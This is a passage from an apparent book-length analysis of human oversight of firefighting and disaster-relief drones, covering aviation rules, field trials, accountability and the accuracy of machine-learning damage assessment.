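A scouting drone's mistakes do little harm as long as people keep checking for themselves. At a small shopping centre in Los Angeles County, firefighters could see no embers, but a drone's thermal camera found several hot spots, which they then soaked. If the camera had missed one, the crew would have been no worse off than without a drone. A wrong map can do more harm, because a commander may use it to decide where to send people.

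Lighting fires from drones became routine earlier than dropping water from them, although it sounds riskier. The ignition spheres are light enough for a fairly small drone, crews prepare the ground beforehand, and a firing boss chooses each place to burn. NWCG (2022), the group that sets common standards for American fire agencies, also required ignition flights to follow a separate memo on the equipment as well as its general drone standards. In February 2026 the agencies updated their process for requesting flight restrictions over controlled burns that use drones or helicopters, according to NIFC.

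A drone that drops a useful amount of water has to be much heavier and fly low, where the helicopters are. Britton Coulson, president of the aerial firefighting company Coulson Aviation USA, told Forrest that his crews couldn't safely share the air with an autonomous Black Hawk that flew its own patterns and didn't communicate. He also doubted that small loads would help crews on the ground. Coulson has a commercial interest because his company sells flights with human pilots, but his worry about communication is reasonable. Supporters reply that self-flying aircraft keep crews out of danger and could work at night, when few others fly.

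### Tests with simulated fires

Operation Fire Swarm 2, held in Fort Worth, Texas, in August 2025, addressed the problem of communication. In *Fire Swarm 2*, Magill (2025) reports that an incident commander planned the response and sent out the aircraft. Search drones then looked for the fire while software planned routes between the fire and several ponds. The search drones sent the fire's location straight to the aircraft carrying water, and the software kept the aircraft apart along the way.

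The organisers called it the first fully autonomous operation of its kind with several aircraft and operators. But the fire was simulated, to avoid starting a real one in the Texas summer, and the water drops were simulated too. A crewed helicopter stood in for the water-carrying drones. The organisers had planned to use two helicopters, but one broke down and they replaced it with a computer simulation. The aircraft flew about five missions in two and a half days.

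The exercise is good evidence that software can schedule aircraft and pass a target from one to another. It provides little evidence about whether a drone could find the edge of a fire through smoke or notice a crew standing under the drop. The helicopter's pilots could also have dealt with a bad route, a safeguard that a real drone would lack.

The XPRIZE Wildfire competition, launched in 2023, set a harder task. In its autonomous systems contest, teams had to find and put out a dangerous fire within 10 minutes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving decoy fires alone. A landscape may also contain campfires and controlled burns, so the system has to decide which fire is the emergency.

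Ten minutes leaves little time to ask a person for approval before launch, because a square of that size is about 32 kilometres across and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers only 17 kilometres in that time. A fire service could launch the drone as soon as the system detected a fire, and have a person check the images and approve the drop during the flight. If nobody approved the drop, the drone would circle or return with its water.

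FireSwarm Solutions, a Canadian company, is developing software for heavy drones that carry about 340 litres. The company told Forrest that the drones would first move water from a lake to a portable tank, carry equipment and help with the work after a fire. They would drop water on active fires later. This order is sensible because a drone that misses a fire may drop its water on somebody, which is more dangerous than wasting some water by missing a tank.

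### Permission to fly out of sight

Large fires are hard to cover with a drone that has to stay in its pilot's sight. Part 107, the American rule for small drones, allows flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) only with a waiver. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, counted more than 657 active BVLOS waivers in mid-2025. Fire services can also use a faster process for emergencies. The FAA's *Emergency Situations* lists fighting wildfires and watching areas under a warning of high fire danger among the flights the agency may approve this way.

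On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed a permanent rule, Part 108, which drew more than a million comments. Congress had required a final rule by 7 December 2026, but the agency missed that deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On 8 December the White House regulatory office was still reviewing the final text, as it had been since 10 July. Operators therefore still need waivers or other special permission, and the details below could change.

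Under the proposal, summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator would get approval for a whole area instead of one flight at a time. The operator would have to show that it has adequate radio or data coverage there and a procedure for losing contact. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from designated places with controlled access. The takeoff rule would suit a drone kept on a fire station roof better than one a crew launches from a roadside. Government agencies can also fly drones as public aircraft, so they wouldn't necessarily have to use Part 108.

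Lower-risk operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate. DroneLife reports that a permit for "civic interest" flights, the category for government work, would cover up to 25 drones in the air at once. The FAA would decide separately, case by case, how many drones one person may supervise.

The proposal would also change who is responsible. Under Part 107, one certified pilot is responsible for each flight. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) explains that Part 108 would shift some responsibility "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations". A certified operator would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators who could intervene in a flight. None of them would need a pilot certificate. The FAA would hold the operator liable for an unsafe outcome, although individuals would remain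 accountable for their own actions.

Holding the organisation responsible lets the FAA restrict its permit, which may matter more to a company than one employee losing a certificate. But a pilot who could lose a certificate has a personal reason to refuse a dangerous flight. A flight coordinator without a certificate would have less protection against a manager who wanted the drone to fly.

Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the proposed rules on who gives way. Drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but in some circumstances aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft. The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026. The Government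 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

NWCG's standards are stricter because they require a fire agency's drone to give way to every crewed aircraft. They don't apply to a parcel company's drone crossing the same valley. A flight restriction would keep that drone out, but somebody has to request one first, and a helicopter may reach a new fire before then. In those first minutes, the pilot would depend on the helicopter's position signal and the drone's ability to receive it.

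Under the proposed rule, institutions would do little to oversee flights as they happen. Operators would report lost connections, unplanned landings and flights into unauthorised areas only afterwards. The FAA acknowledges that it relies on people to follow the rules when nobody is checking.

### Geofences, lost links and shared maps

Some safeguards work without anyone watching because people set them before take-off. One is a geofence, a boundary in the drone's software, usually with a maximum height, that the drone won't cross by itself. But fires move, so a geofence that kept the drone clear of a crew in the morning may enclose the crew by the afternoon. A geofence also restricts only the drone that carries it, so it doesn't keep other aircraft out.

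A lost-link routine determines what the drone does if the connection fails. Suppose a drone is mapping at 200 feet, 3 kilometres from its pilot, when a ridge blocks the signal. The crew has programmed it to climb to 350 feet and fly straight home. The climb takes it clear of trees, but also through more of the altitudes helicopters use. The flight home takes 200 seconds at 15 metres per second, and the pilot can't change the route while the link is down.

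The alternatives also have drawbacks. A drone that lands at once may come down in the fire, and one that hovers until the signal returns may run out of battery. The return routine is safer when other people know it in advance. If the aerial supervisor has the drone's return height and route, they can clear the way by radio. Without that information, the other pilots know only that a drone is somewhere nearby.

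NASA has been working on tools that put such information on a shared map. Its Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations (ACERO) project developed a portable unit about the size of a carry-on suitcase, with a computer and a radio. Crews can use it to share flight plans and see nearby aircraft. NASA tested the system in the hills of Monterey County, California, in March 2025, aiming to let aircraft work at fires at night and in smoke. Fire Swarm 2 used another NASA design, originally meant for managing air taxis over cities.

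NWCG's two smallest classes of drone carry no transponder, so their flights may not appear on a shared map if the crew forgets to enter them. A pilot who sees an empty map may take more risks than one who has no map.

### One pilot and four drones

Fire agencies currently use a team of people for each small drone operation. NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues studied what might happen if one person supervised several drones instead. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, ten certified drone pilots each used a simulated control station to supervise four drones that were mapping a wildfire's progress and the strips bulldozers had cleared to stop it.

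Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. In the other, the weather changed and visibility fell for all four drones. The pilots could respond with three ready-made commands: return to base, land immediately at a chosen site, or take over another drone's remaining route.

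The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. At a score of 50 it recommended a command and selected it on the screen. The pilot could ask why, change the command or choose another, and no command took effect until the pilot confirmed it. Without the assistant, pilots had to notice the trouble themselves from the same battery and weather data.

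| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| One battery draining too fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss of visibility for all drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Most of the unaided pilots didn't notice the failing battery. Two did, but only one of them gave the drone's remaining route to another drone. When visibility fell, the five unaided pilots who acted took an average of 67 seconds to give a command, compared with 34 seconds for all ten pilots with the assistant. This comparison understates the difference because it leaves out the five unaided pilots who never responded.

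Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situational awareness or trust. They designed the study to explore methods, and it had only ten participants. But the battery result is hard to explain by chance. Eight pilots missed the fault without the assistant and acted on it when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, the probability of a split this one-sided would be less than 1 percent, the same as eight coin tosses all landing the same way.

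The workload ratings were low in every condition, and almost the same with the assistant as without it. This doesn't show that four drones are easy to supervise, because a pilot who hasn't noticed a dying battery isn't doing anything about it and may feel comfortable. If a fire service asked its pilots whether they could cope with more drones, pilots who were already missing problems might confidently say yes.

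The fan-out formula, used earlier for robotaxis, has the same weakness, because it assumes that the person knows when a machine needs attention. The assistant helped mainly by asking the person for attention when a machine had a fault that would otherwise have raised no alert.

The researchers had scripted the assistant's messages, so it never overlooked a fault or gave bad advice, as a real one sometimes would. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations, and half carried out a command without previewing it. After months of good advice, pilots would probably check even less, like the drivers who relaxed with Autopilot. A useful next experiment would test pilots with an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

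### Two exercises with Swiss volunteers

The NASA pilots worked at a desk, without a fire crew. For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), Li, Katsiuba and colleagues from the University of Zurich took drones to the exercises of two volunteer fire departments in Switzerland in autumn 2022. One exercise simulated a burning building and the other a forest fire. The 95 participants were 67 firefighters and commanders, 22 bystanders and 6 people who played victims. The team held 50 interviews afterwards.

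Two drones took off from a base about 1,500 metres away, one minute after the alarm. The larger one filmed from above and used a spotlight and loudspeaker to address people. The smaller one searched the building or the forest. Most of the volunteers needed another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive, so for a while the fire service had only the drones at the scene.

Operators behind a curtain controlled the drones while participants believed the machines were acting on their own. The trials therefore show how people react to a drone that seems to make decisions, but not how well software would make them.

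#### The drone officer

The researchers added a role, the drone officer, who stood beside the commander with a tablet, watched the video, judged what mattered and passed it on. Information overload was still the participants' most persistent complaint. The officer at the building fire had trouble picking out the crucial messages under pressure, so for the forest fire the researchers changed the message box and added a list that highlighted important messages. The firefighters liked a pop-up that appeared when a drone found a victim, and asked for a way to rewind and enlarge the video.

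One commander suggested sending some of the information directly to displays in firefighters' helmets. That would reduce the commander's workload, but two people might then act on different information about the same fire. Using a drone officer is simpler and probably better for now, although if the officer overlooks a person in the video, the commander may never hear about it.

#### What the firefighters wanted to decide themselves

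Many participants preferred a drone that suggests options and leaves the decision to a person. One exercise commander imagined a drone loaded with the department's maps and water source data that would propose the best location for him to approve or reject. Firefighters were especially doubtful about letting machines make moral choices during a rescue. Higher-ranking officers were more open to the idea, because a machine can weigh many factors quickly and might make fewer mistakes.

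Some also worried about relying on the drones too much. One firefighter imagined colleagues saying that the drone had searched and found nothing, so everything was fine. Missing a victim is far more serious if nobody goes to look, because a human search can catch the drone's mistakes. A commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission unless he had practised with it ten times.

These opinions come from part-time firefighters in two towns, most of whom were new to the system. Professional crews with their own drone pilots might feel differently. But the firefighters had worked alongside the drones in the dark and under time pressure, so their views are more useful than questionnaire answers about hypothetical drones.

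### Where a drone belongs in the chain of command

In a second paper from the same two trials, *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025) applied Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum. They found substantial uncertainty about who should answer for what a drone does. They attributed it to people being unsure where the drones stood in the hierarchy, and to new kinds of interaction between drones and people that raised accountability problems of their own.

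The interviews in the earlier paper show how the uncertainty about rank can arise. Most firefighters saw the drones as tools, but some compared them to teammates, and one to a co-worker who could make decisions. The researchers called the larger drone the "master" and the smaller one the "soldier" because, in their scenario, the larger drone sent out the smaller one.

Whether a drone's signal counts as information, a suggestion or an order matters in a fire service, where people answer for the orders they give and follow. For example, a drone might shine its light on a clearing and two firefighters might run there, leaving another part of the forest unsearched. The firefighters have to explain their choice if the light was only information, but whoever put the drone in charge has to explain it if the light counted as an order. A department could settle this beforehand by assigning every drone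 to a named officer and stating which of its signals are information, which are suggestions and which are orders.

Drones that speak to the public raise a different problem, because bystanders aren't part of the hierarchy and haven't trained with it. In one trial, a drone told people to go along a fence. Two groups were standing close together, and for a moment neither knew which one it meant. A bystander pointed out that the groups might have walked into each other.

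Several bystanders also hesitated to rely on short instructions, because they didn't see the drone as representing the fire service. They wanted to know more about the fire so they could decide for themselves. The commander at the building fire wanted to tell them less, to avoid panic. He would have preferred drones to direct firefighters rather than the public, since nobody could predict how strangers would respond. Blue lights or fire service markings might make a drone more credible, as participants suggested, but they would also make people more likely to follow a wrong instruction.

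### A blocked exit

Suppose smoke is coming from a sports hall one evening. A drone arrives ten minutes before the fire engine. The commander and the drone officer are still on the road, watching its video on a tablet. The software detects four people behind the hall and finds the nearest exit on the fire service's map. The drone shines a light on them and directs them to leave by the east gate, then flies off to search for others.

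The gate is chained shut because building work began there a month earlier. Three of the four climb over it. The fourth, a woman with a bad knee, has to walk back through the smoke and ends up in hospital.

| Who has to explain | What they have to explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Drone officer | What the video showed, and whether there was time to stop the announcement | The commander |
| Commander | Why the drone could direct people before anyone had checked the exits | The town that runs the fire service |
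| Fire service | Why its map still showed the gate as an exit | The town, and a court if the woman sues |
| Owner of the hall | Why the gate was chained and whether anyone told the fire service | The building authority or a court |
| Maker of the drone | Why the software relied on the map, and whether the camera could have seen the chain | The fire service, as its customer, or a court |

The drone isn't in the table because it can't be the actor in Bovens's terms. It may hold a record of what happened, but it can't justify its choice or face consequences. Every question about the drone therefore has to go to a person or an organisation.

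The woman is also nearly absent from the table, since she appears only if she sues, and she may not know whose drone it was. If a firefighter had sent her to the gate, she could have asked him that evening why he did it. Once the drone has gone, no one person clearly owes her an answer. The fire service could fix this cheaply by having the drone name the service whenever it speaks, and by appointing someone to contact people who were harmed after following the drone's instructions.

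The drone officer would most likely be blamed, as the last person who could have stopped the announcement. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the officer had. An officer with ten seconds, a moving car and a dozen other messages on the screen had very little, and blaming them would clearly be a case of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An investigator would need the wording and time of the announcement, the version of the map and a recording of what was on the tablet, because a log of the flight path alone wouldn't help much.

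Requiring human approval for every instruction might have saved the woman at the gate, but only if the officer knew about the chain, and waiting for approval can also leave people in danger. A more practical rule would depend on the message. The drone could tell people to move away from the building without approval, since that is rarely wrong. It would need an officer's approval to send them to a particular exit, and it would have to keep them in view until they were out. The last condition matters most, because a firefighter at the fence would have seen the woman turn back.

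### The grid for firefighting drones

For the drones that American fire agencies use in late 2026, with the Swiss trials as a guide to what may follow, the oversight grid looks like this:

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | FAA permission; agency standards; the incident commander's approval | Aerial supervisor, where there is one, clears launches and separates aircraft; no body from outside the response watches | Safety reports, accident investigations and courts |
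| Socio-technical | Pilot standards and joint exercises | Pilot directs the flight; a drone officer may filter the information; control weakens as one person supervises more drones | Debriefing with other crews; unclear who answers to members of the public |
| Technical | Route, geofence and lost-link routine | Automatic return; alerts about faults, if the system has them | Flight log and video; records of spoken instructions and of what the supervisor saw aren't assured |

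Operator control during use is stronger here than for robotaxis because most fire drones still have a pilot who directs them throughout. The NWCG (2025) standards treat drone pilot as a separate position at a fire. Control is weaker when one person supervises several drones. NASA's pilots could recall any of their four drones, but most didn't do so when a battery was failing, because they didn't know they needed to.

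Unlike city streets, fires also have an aerial supervisor who knows what the aircraft are doing and can act at once. The FAA's *UAS in Wildfire Response* treats coordination with this supervisor as part of the agencies' normal procedures. This oversight isn't fully independent, but it comes closer than any that a robotaxi company faces during a trip.

That advantage could disappear under the plan that Fire Swarm 2 was meant to support. Its programme manager, Keven Gambold, described a "second shift" in which crewed aircraft fight the fire by day and drones take over for about eight hours at night. The aerial supervisor usually sits in one of the crewed aircraft. If that aircraft lands at dusk with the others, the drones will carry their heaviest loads when nobody is overhead to stop them. The drones would be less likely to hit another aircraft, but there could still be crews on the ground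 in the dark. A supervisor at a ground station with a shared map could take over if the fire service staffs the post all night and gives that person the power to call off a drop.

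## Disaster relief drones beyond the pilot's sight, 2016 to 2026

Relief organisations first used drones mainly as cameras. The United Nations flew surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2006 and mapped displaced people in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, according to *Drones in humanitarian contexts, robot ethics, and the human–robot interaction* (van Wynsberghe and Comes, 2019). Drones began to carry medical supplies in 2013, and aid agencies later tried them for vaccines, blood and HIV tests. Meanwhile, mapping drones took more pictures than people could review, so researchers trained software to grade the damage in them.

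Both changes make mistakes harder to notice. The pilot of a cargo drone can't see it for most of the flight, and an official who receives a list of damaged houses may never look at the pictures. Relief drones therefore need control over both where the aircraft goes and what people do with its output.

### The corridor in Malawi

In UNICEF USA's *UNICEF's Ascent Into the Drone Age*, a UNICEF employee recalls that village health workers in Malawi cycled for four to eight hours to collect medicines. Floods often cut the roads in the rainy season. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover 40 kilometres in 24 minutes.

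The early fixed-wing cargo drones could fly about 150 kilometres but carried at most 4.5 kilograms, and many only 1.5, according to *UAVs in Humanitarian Relief and Wider Development Contexts*. These loads were too small to feed a flooded district. Most of the drones needed a long runway, so they suited dropping medicines better than collecting blood samples.

Such flights are useful only if the drone can leave its pilot's sight. *Malawi launches Africa's first humanitarian drone testing corridor* (Cheney, 2016) reported that the government of Malawi and UNICEF announced a place to test them in December 2016. The site opened in June 2017 as a circle with a 40-kilometre radius around Kasungu aerodrome, according to UNICEF's *Africa's first humanitarian drone testing corridor launched in Malawi* (2017). Companies and universities could fly drones there over about 5,000 square kilometres, up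 to 500 metres above the ground. UNICEF and its partners later used it for long-range medical deliveries.

A corridor replaces the pilot's lookout by reserving airspace for drones, away from other aircraft. It works best where there is little air traffic. DroneLife notes that Malawi chose a remote area with few people and little air traffic, and that the idea won't work everywhere. A successful test at Kasungu is good evidence that a drone can cover the distance and deliver its load, but much weaker evidence that it can fly safely over a crowded camp while rescue helicopters are coming and going.

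Funding has also been a problem. Two cargo projects in Malawi had the health ministry's support and were ready to expand, but their foreign donors had paid only for a short period, according to a statement in Drone News Africa (2026). In a review of the ethics of humanitarian drones, Wang (2021) had asked whether companies would lose interest in aid work once better markets opened. A health service that gives up its motorcycle couriers for a two-year drone project could end up worse off. Local operators may last longer. One company that employs graduates of a UNICEF-supported drone academy has flown medical supplies to a remote part of Malawi.

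### Permission under ICAO's guidance

Outside a corridor, the operator needs permission from the host country's civil aviation authority. For some years, UN agencies negotiated flexible rules with one government after another. Devex's *UN agencies work to balance risks and benefits of drone use* described the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, as "working to play catch up" during this period. ICAO then published *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) For Humanitarian Aid and Emergency Response Guidance*, which is non-binding and can be used by countries that have no drone law yet.

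The guidance offers two routes to approval. For a sudden disaster, the operator fills in a short online form, and an authority that already knows the operator may give conditional approval to use the airspace. For routine deliveries, or when an operator wants approval before a disaster, the authority may ask for much more: a full description of the operation, the manufacturer's declaration of what the drone can do, manuals and a risk assessment.

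In the risk assessment, the operator lists hazards and rates each one for likelihood, from 1 to 5, and for severity. Suppose a drone carrying insulin would cross a weekly market, and its motors have sometimes failed. The operator might rate a failure as "occasional" (4), with a serious injury as the likely result. On ICAO's usual scale, that combination is intolerable. If the operator moves the route to the riverbank, an injury becomes "improbable" (2) and the risk tolerable. The authority must accept the remaining risk before it approves the flight, but the people at the market, who bear the risk, don't take part in the decision.

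Authorities approve flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. The operator has to explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft, either with equipment on board or by reserving a block of airspace. The local air traffic unit must agree to any reservation and announce it to other pilots. The collision between a police drone and a helicopter after the 2025 Texas flood shows why avoiding other aircraft is so important. The operator also needs a procedure for losing the link to the drone, and should have a way to recover the drone or end its flight if the automation fails.

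Many relief supplies, including some medicines, blood samples and lithium batteries, count as dangerous goods. The operator's home country approves their transport, and the host country should review that approval. ICAO also recommends instructions for warning people who find a crashed drone, because villagers can't be expected to recognise the label for infectious substances.

All of this happens before take-off and relies on the authority having staff to read the applications. A small authority whose own office has just flooded may do little more than check that the form is complete. For that reason, letting operators apply in advance is probably the most useful part of the guidance. The guidance doesn't cover who pays if a drone hurts someone.

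### Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa

UN agencies have also tried to coordinate the flights. According to van Wynsberghe and Comes, the UN's humanitarian office recommended in 2014 that aid organisations use drones after natural disasters but not in conflicts, although newcomers to aid work had no duty to follow this advice. The World Food Programme (WFP), which uses drones for purposes including communications and cargo, holds a yearly meeting on them. Aviation and disaster officials from Mozambique attended in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO collaborates with world food programme UAS stakeholders to promote model regulations*.

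Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 185 mph (298 km/h). The government banned all unauthorised drone flights to protect low-flying relief helicopters and asked a local non-profit, Jamaica Flying Labs, to run the drone mapping, according to *The Strongest Hurricane in Jamaica's History Met Its Match* (2026) by Esri, which supplied the mapping software. Government planners divided the worst-hit land into squares of 3 by 3 kilometres and chose which to map first. Each team had a pilot and a spotter.

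WeRobotics' *The Power of Collaboration in the Wake of Hurricane Melissa* (2026) reports that a registry of pilots and a system for assigning flights were ready within 48 hours of landfall. Nepal had needed almost two weeks to set up its permit process in 2015. In 60 days, 26 local and foreign pilots took more than 100,000 pictures and helped map 1,200 square kilometres. The partners had been planning a conference on drones and disasters when the storm came, so they already had relationships that no rule could have created in two days.

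The accounts of this response describe drones mapping, not making deliveries. Pictures of one square could take up 10 gigabytes, and the satellite internet service was too busy for the teams to upload them from the field, so they drove hard drives to a fibre-optic connection in Kingston. A drone could have carried the drives, but Jamaica hadn't written rules for such flights, the kind of delay operators complain about.

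### Who may use the pictures

After Melissa, the processed images went to government and university researchers. Some appeared on a public website, and some are being used to train AI models to recognise damage. The families whose houses appear in the images never chose to contribute to that training.

The main guidance on personal data in drone pictures is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) handbook on data protection in humanitarian action, first published in 2017, which has a chapter on drones. It treats pictures as personal data if someone could identify people from them, alone or with other information. A drone team can hardly ask everyone below for consent, and consent means little from people who fear losing aid if they refuse. An aid organisation therefore needs another justification, such as protecting lives. It should also assess the risks beforehand, collect only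 what it needs, and inform the community where it can.

A typical drone map has a resolution of about 3 centimetres per pixel, so a person seen from above is some 15 pixels wide, too few to make out a face. But anyone can match a roofless house to an address, which might help a thief or a land speculator. Publishing a coarser version, or delaying publication until families have returned, would reduce the risk while still giving rescuers the full map. In a conflict these measures may not be enough, because a map showing where displaced people are sheltering can help attackers find them.

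The handbook is guidance, and the ICRC can't punish an organisation that ignores it. National data protection laws may apply to charities and companies, but UN agencies largely follow their own policies.

### Grading damage after Debby and Helene

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in August and September 2024, Robin Murphy, who studies disaster robots at Texas A&M University, and her colleagues used a machine learning system to grade building damage in drone images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes it as the first such system in operational use at federally declared disasters.

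It works in several steps:

1. A drone photographs an area from above, and mapping software joins the pictures into one large image in which every pixel has a position.
2. The system lays the outlines of known buildings over the image, taken from a public Microsoft dataset.
3. The model labels each pixel inside an outline, and the system combines these into one label for the building: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or unclassified.
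4. A person inspects the results and sends them to emergency managers.

#### Where the labels came from

The model learned from images of past disasters in which people had labelled 21,716 buildings. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) reports that 187 people labelled a larger collection that also includes satellite and aeroplane images. Of these people, 172 were high-school students and 7 were middle-school students. The labellers had about 7 minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of supervised practice, and they typically spent 2 seconds on each building outline in drone images.

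One reviewer then checked every label, and a committee checked them again. The committee changed 6.85 percent of the drone labels, more often raising the damage level than lowering it. In the satellite and aeroplane images, most of its changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone. A single checker who mostly approves what is already on the screen will miss many errors. This matters for the 2024 deployments because a person there also checked a finished result.

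The committee also judged the buildings from the air, and nobody checked its labels against inspections on the ground. A model that matched every label could therefore still miss a cracked foundation under an intact roof.

#### How accurate the grading is

Murphy's group tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it hadn't trained on. It had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. An F1 score combines two questions. Suppose a model marks 100 houses as destroyed and is right about 60, while 80 houses were really destroyed. Its precision is 60 percent (60 of 100) and its recall is 75 percent (60 of 80), so

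F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The macro score is the average over all damage classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A score of 0.554 is useful for deciding where to look first, but too low for deciding which families get help.

| | Test on past disasters | Debby and Helene, 2024 | Florida and Missouri exercise, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4,092 | 415 | 320 |
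| Score | Macro F1 of 0.554 | Not reported | Micro F1 of 0.834 |
| Time for the software | | 18 minutes in total | 3.5 minutes per map, including roads |
| Time to get the images to it | | About a day | About an hour |

*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for 2026, by which time the group was using a newer model in a system called CLARKE. The micro score of 0.834 is weak evidence of a great improvement, because there had been no disaster and only 31 of the 320 buildings showed any damage. A micro score counts every building equally, so when each building gets one label, it is the share of correct labels. If the other 289 buildings all counted as undamaged, a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored 0.90.

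Manzini and colleagues call the building assessment mature, yet they acknowledge that the exercise couldn't test the full range of damage. The exercise supports the narrower claim that the software raises fairly few false alarms in undamaged places, including parts of Missouri unlike the Florida coast, but it can't show how many wrecked houses the software would find.

CLARKE's road assessment failed. It marked 35 percent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent. Shadows, dark tar and road maps that didn't line up with the images caused errors. The group concluded that the road assessment wasn't ready for use.

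#### Who checked the results, and who acted on them

In 2024 members of the research team inspected all the results before emergency managers received them. At Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene, the drone crew had a poor connection and sent a much coarser image than those the model had trained on. The system still graded the houses, but the researchers judged the results invalid and withheld them, according to *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025). When the full image arrived later, the model gave a different label to 82.6 percent of the buildings.

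Building outlines that didn't line up with the image also caused problems, and correcting them at Dekle Beach changed 39.1 percent of the labels. The total of 415 buildings seems to include Dekle Beach, so emergency managers received usable results for fewer than 415.

The software could not warn that an image was unsuitable, so the safeguard was a person who knew what kind of image the model needed. Manzini and colleagues admit that relying on their own team for this isn't sustainable. Moving the computer to the drone crew would avoid the day lost in sending images, but the crew might have no one who could recognise a bad result. A simple automatic check that rejects images coarser than a set limit would have caught the Dekle Beach problem, but not the misplaced outlines.

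The team first sent the results to emergency managers in Florida as map files. During Debby, these soon overloaded the one mapping specialist at an operations centre, so the team added spreadsheets and documents with street addresses. Nobody measured whether any household got help sooner. When the team later trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies, the workers asked only one question about how well the model performed. They mostly wanted results that fitted their existing procedures.

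Which errors matter most depends on how people use the results. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that people using a companion model for roads checked reports of damage at once but largely ignored the roads marked clear. Suppose 10 of 100 roads are blocked and the software flags 15, including 8 of the blocked ones. People check the 15 and lose some time on 7 false alarms, but the other 2 blocked roads stay marked clear until someone, such as an ambulance crew, finds them blocked. Checking a few of the roads marked clear at random would give a rough estimate of how often this happens.

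In May 2026, 23 drone teams practised with CLARKE as part of their normal procedure, and Florida planned to use its building assessment in that year's hurricane season. Manzini and colleagues now insist on a check by someone skilled in machine learning. They warn that supplying results without this check could be negligent misrepresentation, for which the developers might be liable.

### The dispute over humanitarian drones

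Operators argue that caution can also harm people. A health worker who spends a day fetching medicine isn't treating patients, and a permit that takes two weeks is too late for someone who needs insulin tomorrow. Operators can also point to the weaknesses of satellite images as an alternative to drone images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) found that damage labels from the two sources disagreed for 29 percent of 15,814 buildings across three hurricanes, and that the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20 percent compared with the drone labels. An agency that relies on satellite images while it waits for drone permits may overlook people who need help.

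Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a Norwegian legal scholar, objects to how companies have used this urgency. In The Cipher Brief's *The Whimper Not Bang of Humanitarian Drones*, she writes that cargo drone makers openly combine doing good with testing their products, and that flying immature technology over congested cities would be illegal in the West. Aid work always involves risk, but critics distinguish between managing the dangers of a crisis and adding a new one. People who live under a flight path can't decline to take part, as they could in a medical trial, and they may depend on the agency that arranged the flights.

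Van Wynsberghe and Comes are more concerned with how drones affect the relationship between aid workers and the people they help. If a drone delivers the package, the worker learns less about the place and may gradually lose the skill of judging what people need. The recipients lose human contact, may not know who sent the drone or what it records, and may be frightened by it. Van Wynsberghe and Comes want studies of how people react to drones, and think the results should decide whether the flights are acceptable. They also observe that recipients don't pay for aid, so they can't take their money elsewhere when they are unhappy, as customers can.

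Losing human contact is a danger in some uses of drones but hardly applies in others. In Jamaica the pilots stood in the damaged villages, and residents asked for flights to document their losses. The founder of Jamaica Flying Labs had to arrange support for volunteers distressed by what they saw. If a drone saves a village health worker eight hours of cycling, patients may get more human contact. The criticism is much stronger when an agency replaces its own visits with flights, or closes a field office because it can see the area on a screen.

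Whether a flight is an experiment on people who can't refuse depends largely on what would happen without it. When a flood has cut the only road and a child needs a transfusion, a drone with an uncertain record may be the safest choice. The same flight is harder to defend in the dry season, when a motorcycle could bring the blood and the company mainly wants flight hours. Flying over thinly populated farmland is less dangerous in any country, so looser rules aren't always a sign of exploitation. But a company that benefits from them should publish its failures and accept the liability it would have at home.

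Wang, Christen and colleagues developed a tool to help humanitarian organisations consider such values when planning drone projects. Like the voluntary Humanitarian UAV Code of Conduct, it helps those who already want to act well.

### A tailor hurt by a cargo drone

Suppose a UN agency hires a European company to deliver medicines by drone during a flood in a southern African country. The pilot supervises the drone from an office in Europe. A motor fails above a small town, and the drone falls on a tailor and breaks her wrist. She can't work for three months, and she wants an explanation and compensation for her lost income.

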